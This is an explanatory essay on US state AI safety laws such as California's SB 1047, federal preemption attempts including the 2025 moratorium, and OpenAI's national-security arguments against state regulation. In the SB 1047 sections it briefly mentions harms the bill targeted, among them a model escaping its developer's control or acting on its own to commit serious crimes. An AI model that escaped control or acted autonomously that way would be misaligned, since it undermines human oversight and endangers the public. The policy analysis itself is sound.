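# National-security and patchwork arguments in AI developers' opposition to state AI safety bills

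## The state bills and the federal attempt to block them

Since 2024, several American states have written laws for the most capable AI systems, and Congress and the White House have tried more than once to block them. AI developers have taken sides on both the state laws and the federal attempts to stop them. OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed California's first bill in 2024, while Anthropic has given state laws qualified support.

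### Frontier models and the harms at issue

The laws concern frontier models, a loose name for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers, the few companies that train them. Lawmakers need a measurable definition, so they usually set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while a model learns from data. The common threshold is 10^26 operations. The smallest cluster of linked machines that California's 2024 bill covered could perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed it would reach the threshold in a little under twelve days, though real clusters do not sustain their theoretical maximum. Compute is a rough proxy for capability because it does not directly measure what a model can do.

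The harms are rare, or so far hypothetical, and very large. California lawmakers defined them at length in SB 1047, the frontier safety bill that became the model for the argument. Under the text that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a "critical harm" was one of four things:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon that causes mass casualties;
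- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The definition excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It would have covered a model that pieced together a weapon recipe from obscure virology papers, a task that otherwise took an expert.

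Most state AI laws deal with matters such as biased hiring software, deepfakes, and chatbots that talk to children, not with national security. The companies' national-security argument starts from weapons and infrastructure attacks, which federal agencies already work on, but federal proposals to block state law have often covered the everyday rules as well.

### How state and federal law fit together

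A state does not need permission from Congress to protect the health and safety of its residents. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, however, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate some subject. Courts can also find preemption that Congress did not state, typically because a company cannot obey both laws, because the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose, or because federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law. Even where Congress has not acted, courts read the clause giving it power over interstate commerce as a bar on state laws that discriminate against out-of-state business or burden interstate trade far out of proportion to any local benefit.

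How much state law a federal rule displaces depends on whether it sets a ceiling or a floor. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious AI incidents within fifteen days, while California required reports within 72 hours and another state allowed thirty days. Ceiling preemption would bar states from requiring more than the federal rule does, so it would displace California's deadline. Floor preemption would displace only the thirty-day deadline. Both are called preemption, but a ceiling gives developers one rule, while a floor leaves them subject to any stricter rules that states pass.

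A savings clause lists the kinds of state law that a preemption provision leaves in place. Deemed compliance is milder than preemption, since a legislature treats a developer as meeting its rule if the developer already meets a named federal or foreign one.

### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on additional data, took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning itself used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation counts. The dollar figures would change only with inflation, so as computing got cheaper, the cost of a run of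 10^26 operations could fall below $100 million and the bill would no longer cover the model.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut it down promptly. It also had to adopt a written safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for critical harms and under what conditions it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the state's Attorney General the full one on request.

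Under the shutdown duty, a "full shutdown" meant halting training and every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. The duty did not cover copies of open-weight models that other people had downloaded, because the developer no longer controlled them. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of such models. The duty to take reasonable care did cover downloaded copies, including modified ones.

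Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. This prohibition probably gave the state more say over a company's product than any other provision, since the rest concerned documents and procedures.

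Once a model was in use, the bill required its developer to hire an independent auditor every year, beginning in 2026, and required a senior technical officer or someone of higher rank to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, including the theft or escape of a model's parameters and a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. The bill also protected employees who reported problems and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model.

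The Attorney General was the main enforcer and could sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties. For a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

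California's Government Operations Agency would have written yearly regulations on thresholds and audits, along with guidance on preventing harm, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The board would not have enforced the rules. Its members would have included a CBRN weapons expert, a specialist in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and one member each from the AI industry and the open-source community. No member could have held a financial interest in a regulated company.

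Three provisions bear on the later claim that the bill intruded on federal authority. Under the first, the chapter did not apply to the extent that federal law preempted it. The second exempted products and services where the requirements would strictly conflict with a federal government contract. The third required the state's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and from its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress could therefore have overridden the bill at any time, but only by passing a statute.

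### The August 2024 amendments and the veto

The bill that reached the governor was much milder than the one most companies had first attacked. Wiener accepted a large set of amendments on 15 August 2024, which Nathan Calvin listed in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and presented the changes as improvements, but the bill's final text and independent accounts match his description of the main ones.

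The amended bill changed the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The old wording required a developer to provide assurance about an outcome, which is hard to do with systems that behave in unexpected ways. Reasonable care, the ordinary test in American injury law, depends on whether the developer took the precautions a reasonable person would have taken. The amended bill also listed factors for courts to weigh, including the quality of the safety protocol and how it compared with those of rival developers.

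The amendments also limited penalties to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. Previously, the state could seek them for violations that had hurt nobody. The Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction before harm occurred, though Calvin conceded that the bar for one is high. The amendments also dropped the perjury penalty for false certifications and the explicit mention of shutdown and deletion as remedies a court might order.

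Earlier drafts would have created a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee developers. The amendments removed it and moved its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. They also expanded the board from five members to nine. To benefit people who build on open-weight models, they made the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning permanent.

Not every change loosened the bill. Developers now had to publish their protocols and audit reports with redactions, where previously they would have sent them to the Division. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis written before the August changes, audits would have started in 2028, two years later than in the version that passed. Overall, though, the changes moved the bill toward its critics' position. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported a view that the amendments weakened the bill and made it more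 likely to pass.

The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate 30 to 9 the next day, according to Tech Policy Press' legislative tracker, *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the Assembly vote as 49 to 15. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size rather than by how people use them.

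LAist, a Los Angeles news site, reported that OpenAI and other opponents of SB 1047 wanted Congress to regulate AI safety instead of the states. Wiener, the bill's author, agreed and said he probably would not have proposed it if Congress had acted. But he did not believe Congress would act, and said it had passed no major technology regulation since the 1990s apart from its TikTok ban. Much of the later dispute is about what a state should do while Congress does nothing.

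### The moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans proposed to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The provision was Section 43201 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. The version the House passed, as quoted by the New York Law Journal (2025), would have barred states and localities from enforcing, during that period, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

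Section 43201 was an unusual form of preemption because it gave developers no federal rule to follow, and so set neither a floor nor a ceiling for state rules. It appeared in a part of the bill that appropriated money to modernize government information technology. The term "automated decision systems" covers a lot of ordinary software, and Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned that the Senate's similar wording could reach insurance algorithms, self-driving vehicles and the models used to set utility rates. Section 43201 would have blocked both a bill like SB 1047 and a rule against discriminatory hiring software.

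Supporters of the moratorium made their case in the same terms as the companies. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told reporters, according to a story in Fortune (2025). He argued that AI crosses state borders and that the Constitution makes interstate commerce a federal matter. The Constitution does let Congress regulate interstate commerce, but it does not require states to wait until Congress has done so. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the moratorium as the top priority for major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and named two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, among its backers.

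The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the provision on 13 May. On 22 May the House passed the whole package by one vote, 215 to 214. *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* (Sullivan, 2025) called the margin razor-thin. Members were also voting on taxes, border policy and much else, so the vote is weak evidence of how many wanted the moratorium.

The measure was harder to pass in the Senate because of a procedural rule. Republicans planned to pass the package through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority, while most bills need sixty votes to overcome a filibuster. But under reconciliation, senators can object to any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and a plain ban on enforcing state laws is an obvious target. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the measure, gave this as the reason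 for the Senate's redesign. Moreno himself had doubted that the House text could get through.

The Senate Commerce Committee, under Ted Cruz of Texas, proposed text on 5 June that made a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation a condition of funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal scheme to extend internet service. The committee also added $500 million to the program. At least in form, a state could refuse the money and keep enforcing its AI laws.

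Cruz maintained that the moratorium condition applied only to the new $500 million in broadband funding, about 1.2 percent of the program. Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that it applied to all $42.45 billion. States had been allotted their money but had not yet committed it to the companies that would lay the cables. The text blocked commitments under "this section", which she took to mean the entire broadband statute and not just the new sum. She also read it as letting the Commerce Department take back allotted money, which would be subject to the new condition when reissued. She gave the example of Utah, which had been allotted $317 million and already had a law requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. On her account, Utah would have had to stop enforcing that law or put the $317 million at risk.

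Cantwell led the opposition to the measure, and her reading of its disputed text is partisan. If Cruz was right, though, the moratorium was close to voluntary, and a state as large as California could have ignored it. A provision too weak to harm broadband would hardly have delivered the uniform national rule its supporters wanted. The provision failed before anyone had to settle the dispute.

Some Republicans also opposed the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about its effect on state laws on children's online safety and privacy. She negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the pause to five years and exempted certain laws, but the deal collapsed during the Senate's marathon of amendment votes, according to the legal news site Inside Privacy. Blackburn then joined Cantwell and others in offering an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted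 it by 99 votes to 1 at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July 2025, according to *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), a statement from EPIC, a privacy group that had campaigned against the measure. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it.

The 99–1 vote, with only Tillis opposed, shows that a ten-year ban on state AI regulation with no federal standard behind it had almost no defenders once senators had to vote on it alone. It does not prove that the Senate rejects all preemption, although people often cite it as proof. Cruz himself voted to strike the ban. The compromise was already dead by then, so a senator who favored some other form of preemption lost little by voting to strike this one.

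### After the vote

State legislatures continued to pass AI safety laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, a frontier safety law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. SB 1047 would have required such audits in California from the start of 2026.

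Federal efforts to preempt state AI laws continued in late 2025. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) describes how House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill in November. In December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one worked indirectly. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and cut off one portion of BEAD broadband money to states whose laws the administration considers "onerous". An earlier federal attempt had also used broadband funds to put pressure on states.

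Congress then moved from proposing only a ban on state AI laws toward a federal standard that would preempt them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the first such proposal, a bipartisan House draft, in June, and the FRONTIER Act followed in July. After Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, Lori Trahan, the act's Democratic co-author, proposed changing its preemption clause to set a federal minimum that states could exceed. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes industry and state representatives still debating preemption at the start of December, with no comprehensive federal law in place.

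| Date | Where | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | California | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 15 August 2024 | California | Amendments drop the Frontier Model Division and adopt "reasonable care" |
| 29 September 2024 | California | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 22 May 2025 | Congress | House passes the ten-year moratorium, 215 to 214, within the tax package |
| 1 July 2025 | Congress | Senate strikes the moratorium, 99 to 1 |
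| September 2025 | California | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 11 December 2025 | White House | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws |
| December 2025 | New York | Hochul signs the RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027 |
| July 2026 | Illinois | SB 315 becomes law, with annual independent audits |
| 23 July 2026 | Congress | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act |
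| 19 November 2026 | Congress | Trahan proposes floor preemption in place of the bill's original clause |
| 1 December 2026 | Washington | Industry, state and privacy representatives debate preemption, with no comprehensive federal law in place |

Across these fights, developers opposed to state rules have argued that catastrophic AI risk is a national-security matter and so belongs to the federal government. They have also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American firms and that China would gain from the delay.

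## OpenAI's 2024 letter against SB 1047 and the replies to it

OpenAI made its national-security case against SB 1047 in a letter dated 21 August 2024, six days after an Assembly committee amended the bill and a week before the full Assembly voted on it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, addressed the letter to Wiener and sent copies to Newsom and the members of the Assembly. OpenAI also emailed it to PYMNTS, the news site that published *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, so Kwon was probably writing for the public as much as for Wiener.

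### Kwon's argument

Kwon said that OpenAI supported the goal of developing and deploying frontier models safely. He objected to a state government pursuing that goal by law. The argument in OpenAI (2024) comes to six premises:

1. CBRN harms, which SB 1047 set out to prevent, are national-security matters.
2. The expertise for managing them sits in federal bodies: the White House science office, the Commerce Department with its AI Safety Institute, the National Security Council, and the defense and intelligence agencies.
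3. That expertise is scarce. If states compete for the same people and money, they will spread it thinner, and policy will become weaker and more fragmented.
4. International commitments on AI are federal. The Biden administration had already joined the Bletchley Declaration, the G7 Hiroshima Process and the Seoul Declaration, three efforts by governments to coordinate on AI.
5. A clear federal framework would help the United States keep its lead over countries like China, and a patchwork of state laws would not.
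6. SB 1047 would slow innovation in California and lead engineers to leave the state, which would weaken the national lead because so much of the industry is there.

Kwon concluded that the federal government should both write and carry out the rules for frontier models.

Even if the claims about national security and federal expertise are both true, they don't rule out SB 1047. They show that federal agencies are better placed than California to deal with a weapons threat, but not that a California law would make those agencies worse at it. Only the claim about scarce staff supports that conclusion, and Kwon gave no figures for it. By the time he wrote, Wiener had dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have been the main new employer. The bill also tied the state's guidance to the AI Safety Institute's, which limited how far California could diverge from federal policy.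 The annual audits might have been a better basis for the staffing concern, though Kwon did not make this argument. Private auditors would have needed people who can evaluate frontier models, and federal agencies want to hire the same people.

The international agreements are weak evidence for Kwon's conclusion, because none of the three puts a legal duty on a developer. A California testing rule would hardly have contradicted them. Kwon made a better argument about open-weight models, which was that the balance between open and closed models is linked to export controls and investment rules, which are federal. A company that releases a model's parameters in California releases them to the whole world, so a state rule that discourages the release affects other countries too.

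Kwon's largest omission concerned Congress. He compared SB 1047 with a federal framework, but no such framework existed in August 2024, so the practical choice was between a state law and no binding law. His argument therefore needs a seventh premise, either that Congress would act soon or that having no rules for a while was better than having California's. As evidence that Congress would act soon, he cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and three bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed. He presented the three as part of a series of bills "to regulate frontier AI models", but by his own description one would have given congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, another would have widened access to research computing, and the third would have paid for AI education. None would have required a company to test a model before releasing it. President Trump revoked the executive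 order in January 2025.

In OpenAI's letter, Kwon suggested that states write targeted laws on hiring bias and deepfakes, which he offered to work on with state lawmakers, and that they help build data centers and power plants. This would have left states much more power than the moratorium Congress considered the next year, which would have stopped them from enforcing hiring-bias rules as well. Kwon also compared AI with the telephone and the internet, which he said the federal government mainly regulates. The comparison is weaker than he suggested, since state commissions set local telephone rates for most of the twentieth century and California has its own internet privacy law.

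### The members of Congress

Kwon cited several Democrats from California's congressional delegation, mainly Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, who had written to Wiener on 7 August. He quoted her twice, once on technology driving California's prosperity and once on the risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from the state. Both quotations support his claim that the bill would damage California's industry, but not his claims about national security.

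In her letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, Lofgren did not argue that states should leave the subject to Congress. She mentioned her committee's jurisdiction over AI to explain why she was writing. Her main objection was that the science of AI safety was too young. She argued that there were no standardized tests to confirm whether a model could cause a critical harm, yet the bill made developers' liability depend on guidance that nobody had written. She also thought the bill aimed at the wrong risks, because she saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties and plenty of evidence of discrimination and misinformation.

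She also worried that developers would stop releasing open models, which small companies depended on, if the law held them liable when someone else misused those models. She thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. She gave one example to support her claim that companies might withhold products: Meta had recently decided not to release its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe. She blamed Europe's precautionary rules for that decision.

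Kwon and Lofgren opposed SB 1047 for reasons that are in tension. Kwon assumed that the weapons danger is serious enough to belong with the National Security Council, while Lofgren called it hypothetical. If she was right, a federal regulator would also have had little to do beyond research and measurement. The bills OpenAI had endorsed would have funded roughly that, so the two positions can be reconciled, but only if the federal "regulation" in Kwon's letter means much less than the word suggests.

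On 15 August Lofgren and seven other members of California's 52-member House delegation wrote to Newsom, urging him to veto the bill if it reached him. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) names the others as Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They called their intervention "somewhat unusual", according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Their letter repeated Lofgren's points about immature methods and neglected harms. It added that developers cannot completely control what users do with a product, and that trying to certify the results could reduce users' privacy.

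Kwon mentioned Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, alongside this letter, but she had not signed it. In her own statement, she had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported, and judged it more harmful than helpful to California's effort to lead in AI while protecting consumers and intellectual property.

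The eight members had also written before the committee adopted the August amendments, but Kwon used their letter against the amended bill. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the California Assembly, about the new text. They thanked Wiener for improving it and welcomed the new requirement for public reports, but still asked the Assembly to reject it. Kwon did not mention this letter, which would have been more useful to him because, unlike the one he cited, it made the case for federal authority (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024).

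They wrote as politicians who had often resisted preemption. They had defended California's privacy laws and its special powers under the Clean Air Act against colleagues who wanted to override them. Sometimes, though, the federal interest is large enough that a state legislature should defer, and they counted SB 1047 as such a case. They gave several reasons:

- Federal rules should control the physical tools that a weapon-maker needs. Robust controls already exist for many of these threats.
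- California cannot stop someone from releasing a dangerous modified model in another state, and Californians could then download it.
- The United States leads China in AI, and careless rules could cost it that lead.
- Only the federal government can negotiate with other countries and hold them to what they agree.

The point about physical tools is better than anything in Kwon's letter because it explains how a federal measure would prevent an attack that a state measure would not. An attacker with a recipe still needs materials and equipment. But the argument from downloads also applies to a federal law on models, which Lofgren and Eshoo did not intend, because someone can release a model abroad. Their reasoning favors controls on materials over any state or federal law on models. It also has little bearing on cyberattacks, the other large harm in the bill, which need no pathogens or uranium.

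Some of their points were awkward for OpenAI. They feared that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies would influence the regulators and entrench their dominance. They supported the bill's whistleblower protections, "especially given recent reporting", and cited, in a footnote, a Washington Post article on claims that OpenAI had illegally stopped its staff from raising safety risks.

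Deferring to the federal government on SB 1047 was also different from supporting a general ban on state AI laws. When Congress considered a moratorium on such laws in 2025, California House Democrats wrote that it would "decimate the good work" of California and other states.

### Wiener's replies

Wiener answered Lofgren on 11 August and OpenAI on the day its letter appeared. In the first reply, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), he accepted the premise that Kwon would open with ten days later. He wrote that the bill dealt with severe and tangible risks "to national security and public safety", such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid. He noted that OpenAI had itself identified CBRN capabilities as a possible threat from its models. Wiener and Kwon therefore agreed about the kind of danger involved but disagreed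 about whether states should regulate it.

He also corrected Lofgren on the shutdown duty, which did not cover downloaded copies of open models. On the immaturity of the science, he pointed to a draft guide to managing misuse risk that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had just published. He argued that a legislature that waits until standards are completely clear will never legislate. In response to her charge that California was ignoring present harms, he listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, on subjects from election deepfakes to automated decisions. About 30 AI bills were still alive that session. These bills are a good answer to the charge of neglect, but they do less to show that developers could have reliably carried out the tests in SB 1047 in 2024, which was the harder part of her objection.

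In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), a press release from his office, Wiener said that Kwon "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". That is nearly right. Kwon named the safety protocols, the Attorney General and the Board of Frontier Models, but he objected only to their being in a state's hands. He did not claim that the tests were impossible or the penalties too high. Wiener inferred that OpenAI accepted the core provisions as reasonable. This goes a little too far, because OpenAI may have disliked the provisions and still argued only that a state shouldn't set them. But OpenAI had given no public account of how a federal version of the same rules should differ.

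Wiener next argued that the bill asked for safety tests OpenAI had already repeatedly promised to run. If a company is willing to run a test voluntarily, it is hard to see how requiring it by law would drive engineers away or give China the lead. A company might answer that it can revise a promise as the technology changes, and that a statute adds penalties and lawyers. SB 1047 also went beyond the promised tests by requiring yearly audits and incident reports within 72 hours. Kwon could have objected to the cost of any of these but did not.

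Wiener repeated his doubt that Congress would pass a law. He said that if California had followed OpenAI's reasoning, it would never have passed its data privacy law, and its residents would have had no protection while Congress failed to act. Kwon could have replied that privacy is not a weapons matter, but that reply depends entirely on the national-security premise, because the patchwork argument applies just as much to privacy law.

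Wiener also denied that the bill weakened national security, arguing that a company makes the country safer when it tests its products for catastrophic uses. Two former defense officials supported him. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called the bill balanced and said that it picked up where Biden's executive order left off. Andrew Weber had been the assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs, which is almost exactly the expertise that Kwon described as federal. As former officials, they could not speak for their agencies, but their support makes it hard to claim that experts in the field regarded a state law as an intrusion.

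Wiener replied that relocating would not exempt a developer, because the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters. A developer that moved to Texas would have the same duties unless it gave up its customers in California, which he called the fifth largest economy in the world. This removes the incentive to move an office, but it doesn't fully answer the other possibility Lofgren raised, that a company might keep a particular model out of the state, as Meta had done in Europe.

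### The former employees' letter

The day after Kwon's letter, two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders of the technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo of the policy staff, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both chambers in support of the bill. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), they said they had joined the company to make its systems safe and resigned because they no longer trusted it to do so.

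They first wrote that the federal measures and proposed bills Kwon had praised did not protect whistleblowers and would not stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They did not expect Congress to fill the gap, because its leaders had said they were unwilling to pass meaningful AI regulation. They also wrote that if Congress ever did act, it could preempt the California law, a point that damages Kwon's argument more than anything in Wiener's reply. Congress could later override a state law, but not undo a missed chance to prevent a disaster. SB 1047 even had a clause allowing for federal preemption. Someone who wants a single national standard can therefore support a state law in the meantime, and loses only the cost of complying until Congress acts. That cost grows if many states pass different laws, but in August 2024 California's was the only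 such bill close to passing.

Saunders and Kokotajlo, like Wiener, said that developers had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements, in commitments to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. SB 1047 would have let the public see whether a company kept its word, and imposed consequences if it did not. Kwon had cited the White House commitments as a sign that federal policy was working. The two former employees thought the commitments were inadequate because nobody could enforce them, which had also made them easy to sign.

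They backed this with incidents from OpenAI's own record. The company had demanded that departing staff sign away the right to criticize it or risk losing vested equity worth millions of dollars. They wrote that GPT-4 had been deployed in India in violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures. They also cited a major security breach and the firing of a colleague, in part for raising security concerns. They were hostile to the company but had inside knowledge, and they linked to press reports for most of these incidents. The incidents bear on whether the country could safely rely on voluntary promises until the federal government regulated, as Kwon's argument required, but not on whether regulation should come from Washington or Sacramento.

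Saunders and Kokotajlo called the predicted exodus "contrived". They said OpenAI had made the same threat over the European Union's AI Act and had not left. They also contrasted Kwon's approach with that of Anthropic, a rival developer that had asked for specific amendments and then judged the amended bill workable, though they disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had won.

### Newsom's veto message

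Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, the result OpenAI had asked for, but he did not accept its main reason for opposing the bill. In his message to the State Senate, Newsom (2024) disagreed both with people who saw no problem and with those who denied the state "a role in regulating potential national security implications" of AI. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, provided that it rested on evidence and science. He accepted that the state had to require safety protocols and could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

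| Argument against the bill | Who had made it | Newsom's position |
|---|---|---|
| Federal bodies should handle national-security risks | Kwon | Rejected it as a reason for California to stay out |
| California should defer to Congress | Kwon; Lofgren and Eshoo | Rejected it, above all while Congress does nothing |
| A patchwork of state laws would hold back American firms | Kwon | Did not mention it |
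| China could catch up | Kwon; Lofgren and Eshoo | Did not mention it |
| Developers or engineers would leave California | Kwon; Lofgren | Did not mention it, but noted that 32 of the 50 leading AI companies are in the state |
| The bill could hold back innovation | Kwon; Lofgren and her colleagues | Accepted it as a risk |
| The rules lacked an evidentiary basis | Lofgren and her colleagues | Accepted it |

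The influence of the members of Congress on Newsom is easier to see than OpenAI's. Lofgren had written on 7 August that she supported governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same eight words to describe the work of the AI Safety Institute. The shared phrase could be a coincidence, but both also complained that the bill lacked an empirical basis. Kwon had named the Institute as one of the federal bodies that should do the job, whereas Newsom cited its work as an example of the kind of evidence that a state law could draw on.

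Newsom's central objection was not in Kwon's letter. SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he thought this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor had accused the bill of going both too far and not far enough. The two criticisms are consistent if the aim is to regulate by use and measured risk instead of by size. A bill written that way would have reached more companies than SB 1047 did, including many that could not afford OpenAI's compliance staff, so opponents who had worried about small developers got their veto on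 reasoning that favored regulating more of them.

Lofgren welcomed the veto the same day. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), a statement from the House Science Committee's Democrats, she repeated that the federal government should handle the issue and said that Congress and the administration were both moving on it. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* describes how the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation then wrote to Pelosi and to members who had sought the veto. The group urged them to pass nationally the parts of SB 1047 they had said they supported, including whistleblower protections.

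Newsom convened a group of experts to work out what rules the evidence would support. Senator Scott Wiener later introduced SB 53, which his office presented as turning the developers' voluntary safety commitments into law.

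## OpenAI's move from blocking state laws to building on them, 2025–2026

After Newsom's veto, OpenAI asked the federal government to stop states from regulating frontier models. Chris Lehane, then the company's vice president for global affairs, made the request on 13 March 2025 in a set of proposals for the AI Action Plan that the White House was preparing. Kwon had earlier asked California to leave these models to the federal government.

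### A voluntary partnership in exchange for preemption

Lehane (2025) proposed that companies could volunteer to work with the Commerce Department, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute, and keep it informed about their models' risks and new capabilities. In return, the government would give them a single point of contact, classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to federal contracts and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed more than five months earlier.

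Lehane described the partnership as "purely voluntary", so a company that joined would have exchanged a binding state duty for a federal arrangement with no binding duties. Only companies that joined would have received the protection, which suggests that state law would still have applied to the others. The plan was narrower than the moratorium that House Republicans proposed two months later, but neither would have replaced state rules with enforceable federal ones.

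To justify the request, Lehane cited 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Most were unrelated to frontier models, so the preemption he described would have left most of the patchwork in place. He conceded in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

His argument about China was more specific than Kwon's. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party meant to overtake the United States in AI by 2030, and he took the recent R1 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead was narrow. He listed China's advantages as the government's power to direct money, energy and talent, its foreign infrastructure program, its disregard for copyright, and the "regulatory arbitrage" created by American states. By this last item he meant that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones,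 so American companies would bear most of the cost of complying. He gave no estimate of that cost. The argument also applies to a federal safety law, which would be about as hard to enforce against a company in China.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly. Altman's prepared statement did not mention state laws. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) argued that American-led AI must prevail over an authoritarian version, and asked mainly for more chips, energy and data centers.

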